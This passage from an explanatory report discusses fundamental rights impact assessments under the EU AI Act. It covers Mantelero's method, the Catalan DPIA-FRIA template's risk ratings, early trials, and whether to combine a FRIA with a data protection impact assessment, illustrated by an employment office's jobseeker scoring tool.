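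### Who decides what counts as an impact?

In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Moss, Watkins and colleagues compare impact assessments in fields such as the environment, human rights and privacy. They argue that an "impact" is a measurable stand-in for harm, chosen by whoever designs the assessment. If the people who suffer the harm have no part in that choice, an assessment can be accurate and still miss what matters to them.

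The employment office measured how many counselling places went to people who would otherwise stay out of work. Jobseekers might care more that a public office keeps a prediction of their failure on file for two years. Canada makes the same kind of choice for every department at once by assigning 55 points to data and 52 to effects.

Moss and colleagues' point concerns who sets the measures, so it still holds if an assessment needs some fixed measures to let organisations compare systems and finish the work. Before the data analyst begins, an office could ask jobseekers which harms to measure. This would take no more work than asking them to comment at the end.

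### Mantelero's method for rights

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has developed the most detailed method for a FRIA. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the duty's origins and sets out the main parts of a model form. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is not official guidance, adapts the approach for researchers with EU funding. The steps are planning, scoping and identifying the risks, then analysing and managing them.

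The risk tables in DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, show how this kind of analysis works. For each right, the assessor:

1. rates the probability of harm and the exposure, meaning how much of the group it could affect, and combines them into a likelihood
2. rates the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it, and combines them into a severity
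3. combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right.

The separate rating for effort would have helped the employment office. The office gave unthinking use of the score a severity of only 2, although somebody who does not know about the mistake needs a lot of effort to correct it.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method for EU-funded researchers uses four levels for likelihood and severity, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. The ban on averaging matters most. If the office rated the effect on data protection as low, on access to placement services as medium and on equal treatment as very high, an average would suggest a moderate problem and hide the discrimination.

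Rating risks in words instead of numbers avoids the error of multiplying ranks, but it still requires judgement. Someone has to decide whether a medium likelihood and a very high severity make a high or a very high risk, and a table of combinations can hide that decision just as a formula can.

### Trials so far

Most published trials are small. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented a model FRIA in January 2025 with four worked cases, covering education, staff management, healthcare and care for older people. It has since released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right affected (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Dutch public bodies had tried their national guide in 15 projects by 2024.

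Cases like these can show that a team is able to complete the method, but, like the trials of DPIA methods, they reveal little about less willing organisations. The Commission's trial will have the same limits if only volunteers take part. If some participants also completed a necessity test, the AI Office could see how many would have chosen a simpler tool.

### One combined assessment or two?

An organisation that needs both a DPIA and a FRIA can write them as one document, which saves work and prevents contradictions. If the employment office changed its retention period in one document but not the other, two regulators would receive different accounts of the same system. In a combined assessment, anyone who reads the FRIA also sees the DPIA's necessity test.

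The Catalan template shows both the benefit and the danger. It opens with a description of the project that serves both assessments. Of its 64 pages, about 40 belong to the DPIA and only the last five to the FRIA, so a tired team could easily treat fundamental rights as an appendix. The full section on necessity is in the DPIA part, so a project without personal data might skip it, although the opening pages include a question about whether less intrusive methods would give the same results.

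Separate assessments have other advantages. The DPO is an expert on data protection but may know little about equality law or schools, and a separate FRIA gives the organisation a reason to involve someone who knows those subjects. The two documents also go to different authorities, and a market surveillance authority does not need the details of the office's encryption. The drawback is duplication, which tends to produce copied paragraphs that nobody reads.

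The best arrangement is probably to share the analysis and write separate conclusions. The employment office would write one description, one comparison of its four methods and one set of test results. It would use these to prepare a DPIA, with the DPO's opinion, and a FRIA, with advice from an equality specialist and an association of unemployed people. The director would read both before deciding. Where a system uses no personal data, the office would drop the DPIA but keep the comparison of methods, because a tool that works no better than asking three questions would still be a poor use of public money.
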